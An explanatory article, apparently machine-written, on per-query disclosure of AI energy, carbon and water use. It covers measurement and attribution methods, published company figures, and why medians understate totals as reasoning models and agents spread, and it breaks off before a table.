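# Disclosing the resource cost of each AI answer, and whether the format suits other AI transparency rules

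## What a per-query disclosure is and why people want one

A per-query disclosure is a figure or statement that accompanies one answer from an AI system. Most proposals concern the electricity, water or computing used to produce the answer, or the carbon emitted. For example, someone home from the supermarket might ask a chatbot how to cook what they bought and see "0.3 Wh" in small text under the recipe. If a program made the request, the same figure would arrive in a data field beside the answer, and software could add up these figures over a month. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) uses a similar shopping trip to make the point that an app can estimate the carbon dioxide from the drive, but no app can do the same for the question to ChatGPT.

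A query here means one request from a user together with the answer; some writers call it a prompt. The answer comes from a language model, a program that reads and writes text in word fragments called tokens. The model uses energy at two stages, training and inference. Training is the one-off computation that produces the model. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* (2025) describes specialised chips that often run 24 hours a day while the model learns from large amounts of data. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to answer each query. Both take place in data centres, buildings full of servers that need power and cooling. A chatbot answer can have a water figure because the cooling uses water. In modern data centres, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, a liquid coolant draws heat from the server racks through metal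 plates and passes it to a stream of water, which releases the heat outdoors.

The energy used for one answer is usually given in watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, puts an ordinary chatbot answer at about a third of a watt-hour. Using an older estimate for video streaming, the programmer Willison (2025) calculated that 0.34 Wh is equivalent to between five and ten seconds of Netflix.

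### Four levels of disclosure

A company can publish resource figures for a single answer, a model, a data centre, or its whole business over a year. People need different figures depending on what they are deciding.

| Level | What a reader can learn from it | Who has a use for it |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | What this request cost, given its length and settings | A user deciding how to ask; a developer tracking a program's footprint |
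| Model | How one model compares with another on the same kind of task | Anyone choosing a model, including corporate buyers |
| Provider's yearly total | How large a company's footprint is and whether it is growing | Investors, climate regulators, campaigners |
| Data centre | How much power and water one site draws | Neighbours, grid operators, local authorities |

Most of what companies publish today is in the bottom half of the table. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft report company-wide emissions, but OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed none by August 2026 (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026, *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street*). California required both to report emissions from their own operations and from the power they buy by a deadline in November 2026, but the press had reported no filed figures from either company by early December.

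It is hard to work out AI's resource use from company totals, which Marketplace likens to a restaurant receipt that lumps the food in with the drinks. Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told the programme that hardly any technology company reports AI separately. Figures for a single data centre have the same problem, because outsiders often cannot tell whether its servers are running a chatbot or streaming films. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) adds that two data centres can report identical emissions even though one runs efficient search and the other runs models that use far more energy per query.

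Nobody can work out a total from a per-answer figure without knowing how many queries there were. Ebert and colleagues illustrate this with Google's figures. Google put an average web search at 0.3 Wh in 2009, and in 2025 it put the median text prompt to its Gemini model at 0.24 Wh, a fifth less. Over the same years the estimated number of Google searches rose from 792 billion a year to about 5 trillion. If every search in 2025 had gone through Gemini, total energy would have risen about fivefold, but someone who saw only the per-query figures would have concluded that things were improving. (Ebert and colleagues say sixfold, which is roughly the growth in searches alone.)

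### The case for a figure on each answer

Advocates of per-query disclosure start from the fact that users cannot see what resources an answer uses. Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) compares some models to gas guzzlers and others to a Prius, and notes that chatbot users have essentially no way to know which kind they are using. As of late September 2026, no AI company had published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, notes that businesses can easily track their token counts and AI spending but have a much harder time finding out how much energy their AI use consumes.

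Energy use differs widely between models, and users cannot see the difference. The Sustainable AI Group estimates that bigger models such as Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol use nearly four times as much energy on average as the smaller Haiku and Terra, Heatmap News reports. The gap is wider still for reasoning models, which write many intermediate tokens before they answer. Ebert and colleagues present results from AI Energy Score, a project that benchmarks the energy efficiency of models, in which reasoning models used on average 30 times more energy than models without the ability. Some used 150 to 700 times more than the model they were built from. A person who sends every small question to the most powerful model may be using many times the energy needed, with no reason to suspect it.

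Supporters argue that people should be told what resources an answer uses and allowed to choose accordingly. Ebert and colleagues want the law to require figures on inference for each model. They also want users to have a right to select environmentally optimised models, and to opt out of generative AI where a service has added it unnecessarily. The group includes Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, who is among the best-known researchers on AI's energy use.

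This is a good argument for a model-level label, meaning one rating for a whole model. It is less obviously an argument for a figure on every answer. To choose Haiku over Opus, a user needs to know how the two compare. A rating in the menu would show that before the energy is used, whereas a line under the answer comes too late for that query. A per-answer figure would add information about how energy use varies within one model. The same model may answer one question in a sentence and another after thousands of tokens of intermediate work, much of it hidden from the user. Ebert and colleagues report that reasoning models generate between 300 and 800 times more tokens than their non-reasoning equivalents. Two answers of the same length on screen can therefore use very different amounts of energy, and a single rating would average out the difference. The case for a per-answer figure grows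 with this variation, so it is weakest for short text replies that all use about the same amount of energy.

Disclosure might also work even if users don't change their habits. Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's air quality regulator, told Marketplace she hopes public data will pressure companies to clean up. Boris Gamazaychikov, who heads the Sustainable AI Group and co-wrote the paper on regulation, told Heatmap News he hopes companies that think his estimates are wrong will "prove it with some actual data". Totals and comparisons between models seem more useful for that kind of pressure than a figure under each answer.

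Some critics go further and regard per-query figures as a distraction. Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, describes companies handing out "curated nuggets of information" to control the story. Per-query figures could serve that purpose because a third of a watt-hour sounds negligible, even though the industry's total can be serious. For one person sending a few text questions a day, the energy is in fact nearly negligible, and Epoch AI says that many people's queries use very little. The per-query number therefore gives readers a fair answer about whether to feel guilty about a question, but almost no help in judging whether the country needs another gas plant.

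### The format as a template

A wider claim is that if every answer can carry a small structured statement of its electricity use, the same statement could carry other facts, such as the amount of computing behind the answer or risk metadata. Risk metadata is information about possible harm or unreliability, such as a confidence score or a mark that a machine produced the text. The format is attractive because the information arrives with the answer and other software can read it, whereas few users will ever open a long technical document about the model.

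A quantity has to meet four conditions before this can work:

- Someone can measure it. Electricity has meters. No instrument reads off the chance that a paragraph of medical advice will hurt the person who follows it.
- The provider can attribute it to one answer. This is already awkward for energy, because a server works on many people's queries at once and the provider needs a rule for dividing the bill. A model's general ability to help someone with a cyberattack does not divide among its answers at all.
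- An outsider can check it. Otherwise the provider is free to print whatever number looks best.
- The reader can act on it, for instance by switching to a smaller model, asking for a shorter reply or looking a claim up elsewhere.

A fact that fails one of these four conditions may still deserve publication on a label for the model, in an annual report or in a file that a regulator can inspect. Energy is the natural test case because it comes closer to meeting all four than most things people would like to know about AI, although the most famous energy figure met them poorly.

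### Sam Altman's 0.34 watt-hours

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published that figure in an aside in a blog post on 10 June 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, which is what an oven uses in a little over a second or an efficient light bulb in a couple of minutes. He put the water use at 0.000085 gallons, roughly a fifteenth of a teaspoon.

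People seized on Altman's figure because they had little else to go on. According to Brookings, Google, Microsoft and Meta had declined to share per-prompt figures for their models. Headlines were equating one prompt with running a light bulb for 20 minutes, about ten times as long as in Altman's comparison. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed the figure as a small step in the right direction and called it several orders of magnitude below most media estimates. "Several orders of magnitude" seems too strong. One estimate that Brookings cites had ChatGPT using nearly ten times the electricity of a Google search. Based on Google's old figure for a search, that would be about 3 Wh, one order of magnitude above Altman's figure.

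Mytton's list of what Altman left out is more useful. Altman did not define an average query. It could be one exchange or a whole conversation, and the average may or may not include queries that search the web, read a PDF or generate an image. He did not name the model, though some of OpenAI's models need far more computing than others, or say what period the average covers. He also did not give the system boundary, meaning the equipment and activities that the figure counts, so a reader cannot tell whether it includes cooling, storage and networking. Brookings states that the figure excludes training. That is the natural reading of "query", but Altman did not say so, and Mytton treats it as an open question. Altman gave the water figure without a location and did not say whether it counts the water used to generate the electricity. He gave no carbon figure and no method, so nobody outside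 OpenAI can repeat the calculation.

These gaps matter when someone tries to use the number. Ebert and colleagues cite an outside estimate that GPT-5, a reasoning-enabled model OpenAI released later in 2025, uses 18 Wh on average for a medium-length query, and another estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion requests a day. At 18 Wh each, a year of those requests would use as much electricity as roughly 1.6 million American homes; at 0.34 Wh, about 30,000. Both per-query figures could be accurate for different models and kinds of question, but without a definition a reader can't reconcile them.

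OpenAI does not seem to have filled the gaps since. Clark, writing for the Energy Institute, a professional body, noted that after the blog post "no more detail emerged", and in late October 2026 Adolf was still using 0.34 Wh as the company's number. In a podcast that Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water* covered in September 2026, Altman said that 38,000 queries use as much water as producing one California almond. He described this as full accounting that goes beyond a single data centre, but he was speaking from memory, warned that he might be wrong and gave no method. The figure may not be new, since 38,000 queries at the 2025 rate come to about 3.2 gallons, close to one published estimate for an almond.

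Google and the French developer Mistral have done somewhat better. Google gave a method with its figure of 0.24 Wh, and Mistral has also released per-query figures. Ebert and colleagues object that the two sets of figures are not comparable because neither company disclosed its cumulative usage or described its representative prompts. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a paper in *Joule* by Microsoft researchers (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues), estimates the energy used by inference but does not disclose figures for a Microsoft product. Anthropic appears to have published no per-query figure.

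Public demands on these companies in 2026 mostly concerned their overall environmental impact rather than the resources used by each query. In June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on AI companies to measure and disclose their carbon pollution and their use of water and land (St. John, 2026, *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*). In November, OpenAI pledged to report on the impact of its data centres (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*). A month later, the environmental law group ClientEarth and the research organisation Leitmotiv complained to UN human rights experts about OpenAI's emissions. Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's added computing could emit about 116 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2026 and 2030 (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI被指排放将超挪威爱尔兰总和，环保组织向联合国投诉*). The complainants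 want the experts to spell out what OpenAI must do to cut its emissions, assess the risks to human rights and publish its emissions data.

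## Measuring the energy, carbon and water of one answer

Most of the electricity used for a chatbot answer goes to a few specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The rest goes to the server's ordinary processors and memory, and to the data centre's cooling and power equipment. A provider can meter electricity at any of these points, but no meter can isolate the amount used for one question, so the provider also has to divide the measured total among the questions.

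### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a query in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and keeps the intermediate results in memory. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each token. Oviedo and colleagues note that decoding often dominates energy use, because the model can't generate a token until it has generated the one before.

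Long prompts still increase energy use. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the two stages separately on open models. Lengthening prompts from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3 they tested.

Generating text is very inefficient when a chip serves only one person. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, from its memory. One fetch serves every answer the chip is writing, so it uses about the same energy for one user as for two hundred. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured this on an H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One step, which produces one token for each request, took 2.66 joules with a single request and 9.15 joules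 with 256. (A watt-hour is 3,600 joules.) The energy per token fell from 2.66 joules to about 0.036, a factor of 74. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that it fell by a factor of 43 to 47 between one request and 64, also on a single H100.

Providers run requests in batches to reduce the energy used per answer. In continuous batching, new requests join and finished ones leave between steps. Batch size is limited because each conversation takes up memory and a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer for the next token. The energy savings also level off once the chip is busy. The same answer can use more energy at a quiet hour, or on a service that promises speed, because the batches are smaller.

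Mixture-of-experts models save less energy from processing requests together, because each token uses only part of the model's weights and different requests use different parts. When Luo and colleagues went from processing one request to eight at once on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the energy used to fetch weights nearly doubled, from 1.3 to 2.4 joules per step. For the ordinary Qwen model, it rose by 4%.

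### Dividing a shared machine among its users

The simplest rule is to divide a batch's energy equally among its requests. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for image generators, where it works because requests in a batch usually start and finish together. It works badly for text because it would assign as much energy to a one-line reply as to an essay.

Most providers already charge by the token, so splitting energy by tokens is the obvious alternative. Luo and colleagues tested this split against the Shapley value, a standard of fairness from the mathematics of cost sharing. If requests join the machine one after another, the extra energy each one causes depends on which requests came before it. The Shapley value therefore assigns each request its average extra energy across every possible order. Calculating it takes a separate GPU run for each possible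 group of requests, which means 255 runs for eight requests and more than four billion for 32.

The table shows four requests from a batch of eight that the group measured in this way. The whole batch used 1,324 joules, about 0.37 Wh. The token split counts an output token as five input tokens, in line with OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. The equal split assigns each request an eighth of the total.

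| Tokens read | Tokens written | Equal split | Split by tokens | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 14 | 165 J | 14 J | 8 J |
| 173 | 110 | 165 J | 54 J | 50 J |
| 987 | 413 | 165 J | 228 J | 357 J |
| 4,157 | 124 | 165 J | 356 J | 127 J |

The token split assigns the request with the long document nearly three times its fair share of the energy. About 84% of the energy in this batch was shared, mostly for fetching weights, which the machine did 413 times. The request with the long document was present for only 124 of those steps, while the request with the longest answer was present for all of them and ran alone for the last few. The token split assigns about 23% of the batch's energy to the wrong requests, and the equal split about 38%. *JouleShare*, an earlier paper from the same group (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), put the average error for token splitting at roughly a quarter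 across four models and four kinds of work.

A third option, time sharing, divides the shared power equally among the requests active at each instant. Long prompts can distort this split. In one run, a prompt of 7,142 tokens stretched a single step from under 7 milliseconds to 158, and two other requests that were each writing one token were assigned part of the energy used during the delay. The error is modest if the provider has already assigned each request the energy for the work on its own tokens. In groups of eight requests, time sharing then misallocated between 1% and 6% of the energy.

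Luo and colleagues propose dividing the energy by step instead. Each request is assigned the energy for its own tokens, plus an equal part of the shared energy of every step it takes part in. If the shared energy is 2.6 joules a step, a request that generates 100 tokens is assigned 260 joules for the fetching when it runs alone, and 10 joules when 25 others are present throughout. For requests that all start together, this gives exactly the Shapley value, as long as the energy of a step splits into a shared part and a part for each request. When requests come and go, the method needs a correction, which an ordinary processor can calculate afterwards by replaying the schedule. With up to 128 requests on one server, the corrected version misplaced at most about 2% of the energy, compared with 10% to 36% for the token split.

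Without the correction, the bookkeeping added less than 1% to the time of a step, and the software had a figure ready when the answer finished. At least one company already sells something similar. Neuralwatt (2026), which makes power-management software and runs open models for customers, returns an energy figure with every response and added a carbon figure in June 2026. According to Luo and colleagues, Neuralwatt divides the server's energy among the requests in progress by their share of the tokens. They tested that rule on groups of eight requests and found that the error was equivalent to assigning 10% to 18% of the energy to the wrong requests. That seems tolerable for a line of small print under an answer, but customers billed by energy use might object.

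Even a perfectly fair figure for one answer depends on what other people's requests are being processed with it. Luo and colleagues ran 32 requests first on their own and then among 224 others. With the others present, the fair shares of the original 32 fell to between 29% and 86% of what they had been. A user who sent the same question twice could therefore see two quite different figures. A provider could instead quote an average for typical conditions, which would probably be more useful to most readers but would no longer be a measurement of that answer.

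### A formula for one request

Someone without access to the provider's logs can still estimate the energy from the length of the query. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, set out the calculation in full:

Energy (Wh) = power ÷ 3,600 × (input tokens × time per input token + output tokens × time per output token) × PUE × fleet factor

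- Power is what the server draws while it works, in watts. Garland and Heneghan assume 70% of the manufacturer's maximum, because servers that run language models rarely reach the maximum. Dividing by 3,600 turns watt-seconds into watt-hours.
- The time per token, in seconds, is the server's time divided by all the tokens it handles for everyone. A server that writes 2,500 tokens a second across its whole batch spends 0.0004 seconds on each. Batching enters the formula here.
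- PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Garland and Heneghan take a range of 1.05 to 1.40.
- The fleet factor covers machines that the provider keeps running without full work. Garland and Heneghan use 1.31, which they take from Oviedo and colleagues. It combines 8% for the daily rise and fall in demand, 10% for networking and 10% for spare machines.

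Suppose a server with eight H100s reads a 500-token prompt and writes a 300-token answer. It draws 7,200 watts, about 70% of its maximum, and can read 20,000 tokens a second or write 2,500. Reading the prompt takes 500 ÷ 20,000 = 0.025 seconds of the server's time, and writing the answer takes 300 ÷ 2,500 = 0.12 seconds. Drawing 7,200 watts for the combined 0.145 seconds uses 0.29 Wh. A PUE of 1.1 raises this to 0.32 Wh, and the fleet factor raises it to 0.42 Wh.

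The user waits much longer than 0.145 seconds. If 60 people share the server, each sees about 42 tokens a second and waits about seven seconds for the answer. If low demand at night halves the server's total output speed while the power stays the same, the answer uses 0.76 Wh. If the model writes 5,000 tokens instead of 300, perhaps with much of it hidden reasoning, the answer uses 5.8 Wh.

Oviedo and colleagues use a simpler version that leaves out the reading term. For models with more than 200 billion parameters (weights), they estimate a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They apply the fleet factor only when they calculate the total for a whole fleet. Applying it to each query, as Garland and Heneghan do, would raise the median to 0.41 Wh, so this difference in convention alone can raise an estimate by almost a third.

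The inputs are uncertain too. Garland and Heneghan checked their modelled speeds against 13 published benchmark results that they had not used to tune the model, and the speeds were typically off by a factor of about 1.6. They also describe parts of the 1.31 as illustrative assumptions. An estimate like this can distinguish a third of a watt-hour from three watt-hours, but it isn't precise enough to justify a second decimal place.

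### What Google metered

Google can replace most of these assumptions with readings from its own machines. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, August 2025) is still the fullest account of a working service. The team listed every model behind the Gemini app, including the small ones that sort and route prompts, and matched the models to the machines running them. They then recorded the power at the machines' power supplies and the hours each machine spent working or idle. Finally, they multiplied the resulting energy by each site's PUE and divided by the number of prompts over a day or longer.

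This method avoids the problem of dividing up a batch because it produces only an average for each model. To get a median, Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, lined up all the prompts in that order and found the model that had answered the middle one. That model's average in May 2025 was 0.24 Wh. Google preferred a median because a small share of prompts uses far more energy than the rest. The study doesn't give the energy of any individual answer, although people often quote the 0.24 Wh figure as if it did.

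The boundary has four parts:

| Part | Energy per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines kept ready for a surge or a failure | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling, power conversion and other building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

The study also gives a figure of 0.10 Wh to show the result of a narrower method, which counts only the working chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres. Across all the data centres, the chips alone use 0.14 Wh. Including the less efficient sites therefore explains about 0.04 Wh of the gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh, and counting more equipment explains the other 0.10 Wh.

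Google's readings can be used to check the fleet factor of 1.31. Idle machines added about 10% to the energy used by Google's working ones, whereas the two comparable parts of the factor, for uneven demand and spare machines, together add 19%. Google may be better than most at keeping its machines busy. The rest of the difference is due to networking inside the data centre, for which Oviedo and colleagues add 10%, while Google estimates that it uses a negligible amount of energy for a text prompt.

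The study leaves out the internet connection and the user's own phone or laptop because Google doesn't control them. It also leaves out data storage and model training, and it covers only text prompts. Images and video would need separate figures, and those for video would be much larger. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured open video generators and found that one clip took between 7 and 322 Wh for the chips alone. The top of that range equals the energy used by more than 1,300 median Gemini prompts.

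Google disclosed much more than Altman did with his figure of 0.34 Wh. But it did not publish the length of its prompts, the hardware or the mix of models, so although outsiders can follow its method, they cannot check its numbers against the formula above.

### From electricity to carbon

The carbon emissions from an answer equal the energy it used multiplied by the grams of carbon dioxide equivalent emitted per kilowatt-hour. The difficulty is choosing this emissions factor. Location-based accounting uses the average emissions of the grids where the data centres are. Market-based accounting starts with the same average but credits the company for clean power it has bought under contract, even if the electricity that reached its servers came partly from gas or coal.

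For 2024, Google's location-based factor was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour and its market-based factor was 94. Elsworth and colleagues use the market-based one. The calculation for the median prompt under each rule is as follows:

| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Grams per kWh | 94 | 345 |
| Electricity for 0.24 Wh | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| Making the hardware, and other direct emissions | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
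| Total | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |

Google rounds the first total to 0.03 grams. Under the other rule the same answer emits nearly three times as much.

The choice of rule also changes the trend. Between 2023 and 2024, the carbon intensity of Google's electricity fell 30% by the market-based measure, from 135 grams to 94, but only 6% by the location-based measure, from 366 to 345. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from contracts for clean power.

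Market-based figures give a company credit for paying for wind and solar farms, some of which might not exist otherwise, and without that credit it has less reason to pay. Location-based figures are closer to what people assume when they read that an answer emitted a certain number of grams, and they let a reader compare two providers without judging the quality of their contracts. The location-based figure seems the better choice for a line under an answer, with the market-based one beside it if there is room. If a provider printed only the market-based figure, it could cut the carbon on the label by signing contracts, with no change in the computing or the local grid.

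Both of Google's factors are yearly averages across its data centres, so they hide differences between places and times of day. Neuralwatt uses live data on the grid that powers each request. It cites analyses in which the same work causes up to 30 times the emissions on a grid dominated by coal. A per-answer figure based on live data could therefore help a business choose where and when to run a job, which an annual report can't do, but most chatbot users don't have that choice.

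### From electricity to water

Data centres use water for cooling because evaporation removes heat with less electricity than fans and chillers need. Google counts the water it takes in and doesn't return, most of which evaporates. In 2024 this came to 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. The median prompt uses about 0.22 Wh, excluding building overhead, so its water use is roughly 0.22 × 1.15 = 0.25 millilitres. Google reports 0.26 millilitres (five drops, by its comparison), presumably because it worked from unrounded numbers.

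Google's figure covers only the water used on site, and leaves out the water used to generate the electricity. Many power stations that boil water to drive turbines also evaporate water for cooling, while wind turbines and solar panels use hardly any. Each litre that power stations evaporate per kilowatt-hour adds 0.24 millilitres to the median prompt. If the supply needed two litres per kilowatt-hour, the total would be about 0.74 millilitres, nearly three times the published figure but still a tiny amount of water.

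Elsworth and colleagues describe their result as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates, including Mistral's 45 millilitres for a 400-token answer. The two are hard to compare because Mistral's number comes from a lifecycle assessment, which normally counts water used to generate power and make equipment. Some of the gap may reflect real efficiency, but nobody can say how much until both companies' figures cover the same water uses.

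Counting only on-site water can also make a data centre look better when it has moved some of its water use elsewhere. Google plans to cool its new data centres in dry regions with air, which would bring their on-site water use close to zero. That is probably sensible where water is scarce, but air cooling usually takes more electricity, and if the extra power comes from a station that evaporates water, that water offsets some of the saving. A fleet-wide average also doesn't show readers where the water for their answer came from, and a millilitre matters more in a desert than beside a large river.

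### Why laboratory figures differ

Researchers without access to a company's machines measure open models on hardware they own or rent. The best-known effort is ML.ENERGY, a project at the University of Michigan. Its benchmark sends a server more requests than it can process at once and waits until the batch is full. It then measures the energy the GPUs use, divides it by the number of tokens they generate in that period, and multiplies the result by the average number of tokens in an answer. The measurement excludes the start and end of each run, when the batch is partly empty and energy per token is higher.

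The project measures actual power because the common shortcut, multiplying a chip's rated maximum power by the running time, gives poor estimates. In the worst case Chung and colleagues found, it overstated energy use by a factor of 4.1.

The 2026 round covered 46 models. Ordinary conversation took 184 joules per answer on average, or 0.05 Wh. Difficult science questions, with reasoning switched on, took 4,625 joules, or 1.3 Wh. Most of the difference comes from the length of the answers, but longer answers also use more energy per token because they fill the chip's memory, so it can serve fewer users at once. Qwen 3 32B generated 11 times as many tokens on the science questions as in conversation and used 23 times the energy. A provider that converted tokens into energy at the rate for short chats would understate the energy used for these science answers by about half.

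TokenPowerBench measures the power used by the processors and memory as well as the GPUs and, where the sensors exist, by the whole server. Niu and colleagues found that GPUs typically account for over 60% of the energy, which is in line with Google's figure of 70% for the working parts of its machines. They also state that energy rises faster than model size, but in their own measurements it rose more slowly, with a Llama model that had 70 times the parameters using 7.3 times the energy per token.

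Laboratory measurements of one model's energy use can differ widely. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Oviedo and colleagues list 1.72 Wh per query from AI Energy Score and 0.04 Wh from ML.ENERGY. The prompts differed, but the main reason for the gap is that AI Energy Score runs one query at a time, so the energy used to fetch the model's weights is not shared across queries. Its designers chose this to make models easier to compare. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that the same model uses 0.09 Wh per query in a busy data centre, including the whole server and cooling.

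Laboratory tests of single queries can therefore overestimate the energy a popular service uses per answer, while tests with full batches that count only the GPUs can underestimate it. Google's breakdown gives a rough correction for the underestimates, since the whole system used about 1.7 times the energy of the working chips. Journalists at MIT Technology Review had earlier made a similar correction by doubling ML.ENERGY's numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Energy per token* describes a different measure, which divides the power a facility has set aside by the rate at which it produces tokens. This is useful for planning a power connection, but it will usually exceed what the machines draw.

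Which of two models uses less energy can depend on how busy the server is, so a correction factor can't fix a ranking. Chung and colleagues compared two small Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Small. Small has nearly twice the parameters but needs less memory for each conversation, and in large batches it can use less energy than Mini. The 2026 measurements show a similar reversal for models that store their numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, a common way to save energy. With 8 to 16 requests at a time, the 8-bit versions used more energy than the 16-bit versions in all seven comparisons, but with 65 to 256 requests they used less in 11 out of 12. A model-level label based on single queries could therefore lead a company with busy servers to choose the less efficient model.

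## Which number to report: typical queries, long tasks and agents

A provider that knows how much energy millions of answers used still has to choose which figure to publish. Google chose a median, and Altman gave an unspecified "average". The choice matters because a few answers use far more energy than the rest. The gap has grown as people have moved from chatbots to agents, which carry out a task through many model calls after one instruction.

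### The median and the total

Suppose someone sends ten queries in a day, which use these amounts of energy in watt-hours:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8, 6.0

The two middle values are both 0.3, so the median is 0.3 Wh. The total is 10 Wh, so the mean is 1 Wh. Anyone who multiplied the median by ten would get 3 Wh and miss 70% of the energy. The last query, perhaps a hard maths problem, used 60% of the total. If it had used 12 Wh instead of 6, the total would have been 16 Wh and the median would still have been 0.3 Wh.

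A median can even fall while the total rises. Suppose the same person's email program starts sending ten requests a day, at 0.05 Wh each, to suggest replies. The daily total rises to 10.5 Wh, but the median of the twenty requests drops to 0.075 Wh. A company that added this feature could truthfully announce that its typical request now used 75% less energy. The mean would fall too, to about 0.53 Wh, but multiplying it by the number of requests would still give the total.

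The median fairly represents how much energy an ordinary question uses, and one enormous request can't distort it. The mean needs a very large sample to be stable, because rare requests use so much of the energy. But only the mean can be multiplied by the number of requests to get the total.

### A university's electricity

In November 2026 Garland and Heneghan, of Griffith University in Australia, estimated how far wrong an institution would go if it relied on a typical figure. Their model generates requests of six kinds at random and applies the formula for one request from the previous section to each. These are the results in watt-hours:

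| Kind of request | Median | Mean | 95% of requests use less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Long document | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Code completion | 0.21 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| Answer drawn from retrieved documents | 0.46 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.4 | 5.5 | 20 |
| All requests | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.8 |

Mean electricity use across all requests is 2.7 times the median. The 10% of requests that use the most electricity account for 58% of the total, and the top 1% account for 23%.

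Garland and Heneghan's overall median of 0.30 Wh is close to the figures from Google (0.24), Microsoft's researchers (0.31) and OpenAI (0.34). They find this reassuring because they did not tune the model to match. But the agreement with Microsoft is weaker evidence than it looks, because they took several settings, including the fleet factor, from the Microsoft paper. The overall median also depends on the mix of request types they chose.

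They quote an opinion piece in the Washington Post that likens asking a chatbot 100 questions to heating up a burrito. The comparison is based on a median. In their model, 100 requests at the median would use 30 Wh, but 100 requests drawn from the whole mix would use 80 Wh on average.

The case study is a representative Australian university with 20,000 students. An administrator there might multiply the number of messages that staff and students send by a typical figure of 0.3 Wh. The table compares the result with the model's full estimate for a year:

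| | 2026, current use | 2026, with university support | 2030, heavy use of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from people | 17 million | 32 million | 65 million |
| Calls to a model | 19 million | 44 million | 140 million |
| Messages × median | 5.1 MWh | 9.5 MWh | 19 MWh |
| Full estimate | 17 MWh | 54 MWh | 287 MWh |
| Full estimate ÷ simple one | 3.4 | 5.7 | 15 |

(A box at the front of the paper gives the error as a factor of two to six, which doesn't match these totals.)

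The error comes from the skew already described, which contributes a factor of 2.7 in every scenario, and from the work behind each message. An agent may call a model several times to plan, search and read the results, and these calls often use more energy than ordinary ones because the agent feeds in documents and the output of its tools. For current use, there are 1.13 calls per message, and each uses about 1.1 times the energy of the average request in the table above. Multiplying 2.7 by 1.13 and 1.1 gives 3.4. In the 2030 scenario, there are 2.17 calls per message, and each uses 2.6 times the energy of that average request, which gives 15. Skew therefore explains most of the error today, while agents would explain most of it in the 2030 scenario, where they use 78% of the electricity.

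Some of the inputs are supported by data. Garland and Heneghan assume that active users send about 30 messages a week in 2026, and ChatGPT data and reports from two American universities give between 26 and 49. Other inputs are assumptions, including the mix of tasks, the design of the commercial models, the number of calls an agent makes, and the extra text that some of those calls have to read (between 3,000 and 50,000 tokens each). The 2030 scenario, with about 80 messages a week, is a deliberate stress test. The factor of 3.4 is therefore a plausible estimate for today, but the factor of 15 depends on agents spreading as the scenario assumes.

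The 2030 scenario also leaves out future efficiency gains. An eightfold gain would cut the 287 MWh to 36 MWh, about twice the current level. If the gain applied equally to all requests, the factor of 15 would not change, because the median would fall by the same proportion.

These are small amounts of electricity for an institution of this size. By the household average that Ebert and colleagues use, the 17 MWh estimated for current use would supply fewer than two American homes for a year, and the 287 MWh estimated for 2030 would supply about 27. Both estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 3 to 47 MWh for current use and 42 to 831 MWh for 2030.

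### Reasoning models and the length of answers

Reasoning models are one source of the skew. In the December 2025 round of AI Energy Score, which Luccioni and Gamazaychikov lead, they used 30 times more energy on average than models that lacked the ability to reason or had it switched off. Metz and Bass (2025) report in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* that the team ran 40 open models on the same hardware and gave each one 1,000 prompts, ranging from who won a particular Super Bowl to hard maths problems.

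The ratio varies widely between individual models. The table shows the energy that the GPUs used per prompt:

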